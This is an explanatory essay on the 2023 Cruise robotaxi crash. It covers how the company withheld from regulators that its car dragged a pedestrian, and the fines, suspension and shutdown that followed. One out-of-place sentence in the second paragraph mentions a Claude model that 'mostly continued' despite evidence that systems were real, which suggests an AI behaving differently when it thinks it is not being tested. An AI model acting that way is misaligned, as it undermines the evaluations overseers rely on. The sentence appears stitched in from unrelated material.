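Doing nothing is much more dangerous in some systems than in others. If a plane is about to stall, a system that does not act because its sensors disagree could let everyone on board die. Boeing and Airbus had to weigh that danger against the danger of a false alarm. For the Cruise car, waiting carried almost no risk, so Cruise had less excuse than the aircraft makers for letting its system act on an uncertain reading.

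The cases also call for different repairs. Boeing could compare two sensors already on the plane, and Airbus could change how its computers handled repeated spikes. Zoox and Cruise had the harder job of detecting a person in a place their sensors covered badly. Until they can do that reliably, there is good reason to make the car wait. Better information would not have been enough for the Claude model in the most serious incident, because it mostly continued despite stronger evidence that the systems were real.

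## How the dragging came to light and what followed

On the night of October 2, Cruise's managers seem not to have known that their car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company's first meeting with officials the next morning, yet Cruise kept describing the crash without mentioning it. Every fine the company later paid was for failing to disclose the dragging, not for the pullover.

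### The first night

The remote assistance staff in Arizona had the earliest chance to notice the dragging because they connected while the car was pulling over. Koopman writes that they "seemed to know of the dragging essentially immediately". But neither of the staff remarks in the interviewer's notes mentions a person under a moving car, so his claim goes slightly beyond his evidence. According to Quinn Emanuel's report in Cruise's filing with the state utilities commission, the company did not interview these staff until October 10 and 12.

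The contractor who photographed the trail of blood also partly understood what had happened. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel, and he assumed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in an internal database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but its records don't show who looked at the photographs.

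Cruise first classed the crash as "Sev-1" and raised it to the more serious "Sev-0" by 11:30 p.m. More than 200 employees joined an online "war room" that night and the next day. They had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan and then the Cruise car hitting the woman, but not the pullover. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, partly because the fire department's statement had left out the Nissan. This coverage was unfair to Cruise, and its executives became absorbed in correcting it.

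At 12:16 a.m., communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was wrong, but they had seen only the short clip. The public statement Cruise posted at 12:53 a.m. left out the pullover for the same reason. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night.

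The best evidence, a full 45-second recording from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data at 6:28 a.m., so nobody watched the recording for four hours.

Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, inferred from technical data at the remote assistance center that the car had moved one or two car lengths, probably with the woman underneath. He posted this in the war room channel at 3:45 a.m., when 77 employees were in it. Managers discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. In total, 109 people attended the two meetings, along with employees in five conference rooms.

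### The statement Cruise chose not to correct

At the 6:45 meeting, senior leaders considered amending the public statement and decided against it. One participant recalled the reasoning as "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". An employee wrote in a message that day that the leadership was leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

Cruise kept repeating the "complete stop" claim to reporters well into the afternoon, though senior communications staff knew by then that it was false. It also kept showing reporters a slowed-down version of the short clip. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget all published some version of the claim. Cruise did not drop it until October 13, after a company lawyer objected.

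The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith replies that the company had already shared something, and concludes that at some point the company began misleading the public intentionally. The timing supports his conclusion. Cruise's statement was an honest mistake at midnight, but people kept giving it out after they knew that the car had moved.

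On October 5, a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise about a claim by Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise decided not to answer. *Forbes* published the claim the next day, in what was apparently the first public report of the dragging. Peskin had heard it from first responders, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

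### What officials saw on October 3

Cruise planned to play the full video in its meetings with officials, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Wood played it each time from a home computer with a poor internet connection.

Cruise met first with the mayor's transportation adviser. According to a Cruise vice president at the meeting, the adviser noticed that the car moved again but didn't ask about dragging. The vice president didn't know about the dragging either.

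The meeting with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, began at 10:30 a.m. Beforehand, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes, and the team had prepared an answer about it. During the meeting the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that Wood also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise described the rest of the video, and the team later marked the prepared question about the movement "[Not discussed]".

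Participants also remembered someone saying that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, but they disagree about whether Wood or a federal official said it first. The remark probably referred to keeping the car still during the rescue, but it could easily have led the officials to believe that the car had never moved. Cruise's lawyers were worrying about this possibility three weeks later.

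#### The dispute with the DMV

The DMV met Cruise at 11:30 a.m. Most Cruise participants say Wood played the full video, though it glitched. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. One Cruise participant shares the DMV's recollection. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which video he had played.

Quinn Emanuel concludes that Wood probably played the full video, or tried to, and that connection problems probably kept the officials from seeing the end. The firm interviewed no regulators, so it heard directly from only one side, but its conclusion is still plausible. On October 13, Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, from six cameras. According to Cruise employees, a DMV official immediately objected that this was not what the department had seen before, and asked, "where is the 9 camera view?"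 That suggests the officials had seen at least the start of the full video, unless the shorter clip also showed nine camera views.

A meeting later on October 3 suggests that they had not seen the end of the video. At 3:30 p.m., Wood played the full video without technical trouble for the city's police, fire and transportation agencies. A fire official noticed the second movement at once and asked to see it again, and the group watched it as many as half a dozen times. Somebody asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said it was. A Cruise employee who was watching for the first time compared seeing the car move again to a "jolt of lightning".

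Eight state officials attended the DMV meeting remotely. If the end of the video had played clearly, at least one of them would probably have asked about it, even though some participants recalled officials looking away in shock. Cruise and the DMV may therefore both be describing the meeting honestly.

Quinn Emanuel recognizes that the argument about the video also matters less than it seems, because nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. At most, Wood mentioned that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", and no one would infer from that phrase that a woman was under the car.

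Some employees later said they had heard that a colleague at the meeting was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed, and had said something like "we dodged a bullet". Most of these accounts are secondhand, and Quinn Emanuel rightly answers that relief afterward does not prove a plan to deceive beforehand. But anyone who felt relieved knew that the regulator had missed something important, and Cruise still didn't call back to explain.

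#### The call to the utilities commission

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) heard about the crash by telephone. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) relies on a sworn statement by the analyst who took the call. According to her, Cruise's representative said the car had stopped immediately on impact, and he neither showed nor offered any video.

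The representative told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered her the video and she had declined it. A colleague's written comment from October 10, before any dispute with the commission arose, supports this claim. But he was working from approved talking points that left out the pullover, and he didn't mention the dragging. The commission received the full video on October 19. Even then, Cruise described the car pulling out of the lane in its written answers but did not state that the car had dragged anyone.

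### The reports to the federal regulator

NHTSA requires a written report within a day of a serious robotaxi crash and an update on the tenth day. The agency asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form.

A Cruise paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to three people for approval. One was the deputy general counsel who had called the car's movement the biggest issue that morning. Another was a lawyer who had remarked after the NHTSA meeting that the video cut out before the car moved again. The reviewers made a few edits, including changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody raised the pullover. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3.

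For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news and misread a reply that concerned only the woman's medical condition. He then filed the same account with a note that there were no updates. Quinn Emanuel dates this filing to October 10 and the regulator dates it to October 11. Either way, *Forbes* had already published the story. Cruise first described the movement in a report of November 3, after General Motors (GM) urged it to, though even there it used the phrase "pulling the individual forward".

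Cruise's best defense is that it sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on October 3, about an hour before filing the first report. This shows that Cruise had no consistent plan to hide the dragging from NHTSA, but it doesn't excuse the reports. The form asked for a written account, and two of the people who received the draft knew that it left out the dragging, the most important event after the crash.

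### The suspension

NHTSA officials found the dragging by watching the video. On October 13 one of them raised it with Cruise, and three days later the agency opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, which it didn't name. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department, and a highway patrol official told the company it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

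On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. The department cited the car's behavior, which raised doubts about whether Cruise's cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which had made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety. Cruise could keep testing with safety drivers. To get its permits back, it had to explain what had caused the crash and why it had not shared complete data at first.

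The DMV's first reason for the suspension would have applied even if Cruise had been completely open, so Quinn Emanuel is only half right to call the suspension a "proverbial self-inflicted wound" that resulted directly from how Cruise dealt with its regulators. A frank account on October 3 might have led to an earlier suspension, but it could also have led to a shorter one, because the DMV would have had less reason to doubt what Cruise told it next.

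Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city within days and then recalled its software. It also published a blog post claiming that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the CPUC. The commission considered this claim misleading, and the post became part of the case against the company.

### The fines and the settlements

On December 1, 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face penalties for withholding a full account of the incident for 15 days. Cruise offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. In January 2024, a judge denied the request for mediation because Cruise was the only party to the case and would be "negotiating against and with itself" (CPUC, 2024). The commission settled in June 2024 for $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024).

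News reports called this the maximum, and it was the daily maximum under the section of state law that covers permits for passenger carriers such as Cruise. The commission's order had also cited a section on public utilities that allows up to $100,000 per offense and counts each day separately. The fine under that section could have reached $1.5 million. But the section applies only where the law provides no other penalty, so the commission may have had good reason not to use it. The commission also turned down a request from San Francisco's transportation agency for an independent investigation and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report instead, according to SFist (2024).

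Cruise paid a larger penalty to NHTSA, $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports, under a *Consent Order* dated September 26, 2024. When Cruise reviewed its older crash reports, it found four others that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order also required Cruise to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for two years, until September 2026 unless the agency extended the term. The order did not cover how the cars drove, which NHTSA investigated separately until January 2025.

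The criminal case came last. In January 2024, *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation into the gruesome Cruise robotaxi* (Liedtke, 2024) reported that federal prosecutors were looking into the crash. That November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Prosecutors gave the company credit for cooperating and for publishing its internal investigation.

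The charge specifies an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. That is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise employees meant to mislead regulators. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and prosecutors did not identify in their announcement which employees had the intent. Still, Cruise's admission makes the law firm's conclusion look generous, at least about the written reports.

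The largest reported payment went to the injured woman, who settled with Cruise for more than $8 million, Mathews reported in May 2024.

| Date | Who acted | Consequence | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | The maneuver and the disclosure |
| Reported May 2024 | Cruise and the pedestrian | Settlement of more than $8 million | Her injuries |
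| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | The disclosure |
| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | The disclosure |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year agreement | The disclosure |

The three government penalties total about $2.1 million. Mission Local put Cruise's losses in the months before the suspension at about $263 million a month, so the fines equaled roughly six hours of losses. Losing the permits was far more costly, because Cruise could no longer run the service that was supposed to justify the spending.

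### The end of the robotaxi business

Kyle Vogt resigned as chief executive in November 2023. On December 14, Cruise announced it was cutting 24 percent of its workforce. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators also left. The cuts made the investigation harder, because some people who had been at the scene or on the remote assistance desk declined to talk to Quinn Emanuel's lawyers or never replied.

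Cruise later returned to some cities with safety drivers in its cars but never again carried passengers without a driver. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. In February 2025, Cruise laid off about half of its remaining staff, and GM absorbed what was left into its work on driver assistance.

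Cruise was already losing money very quickly, which also contributed to that decision, and GM might have given up on the company even without the crash. But the suspension halted Cruise's expansion while competitors kept growing, which made the losses much harder to justify. GM has kept some of the technology. In October 2025 it announced plans for a Cadillac that would let drivers take their eyes off the road from 2028, drawing partly on Cruise's work.
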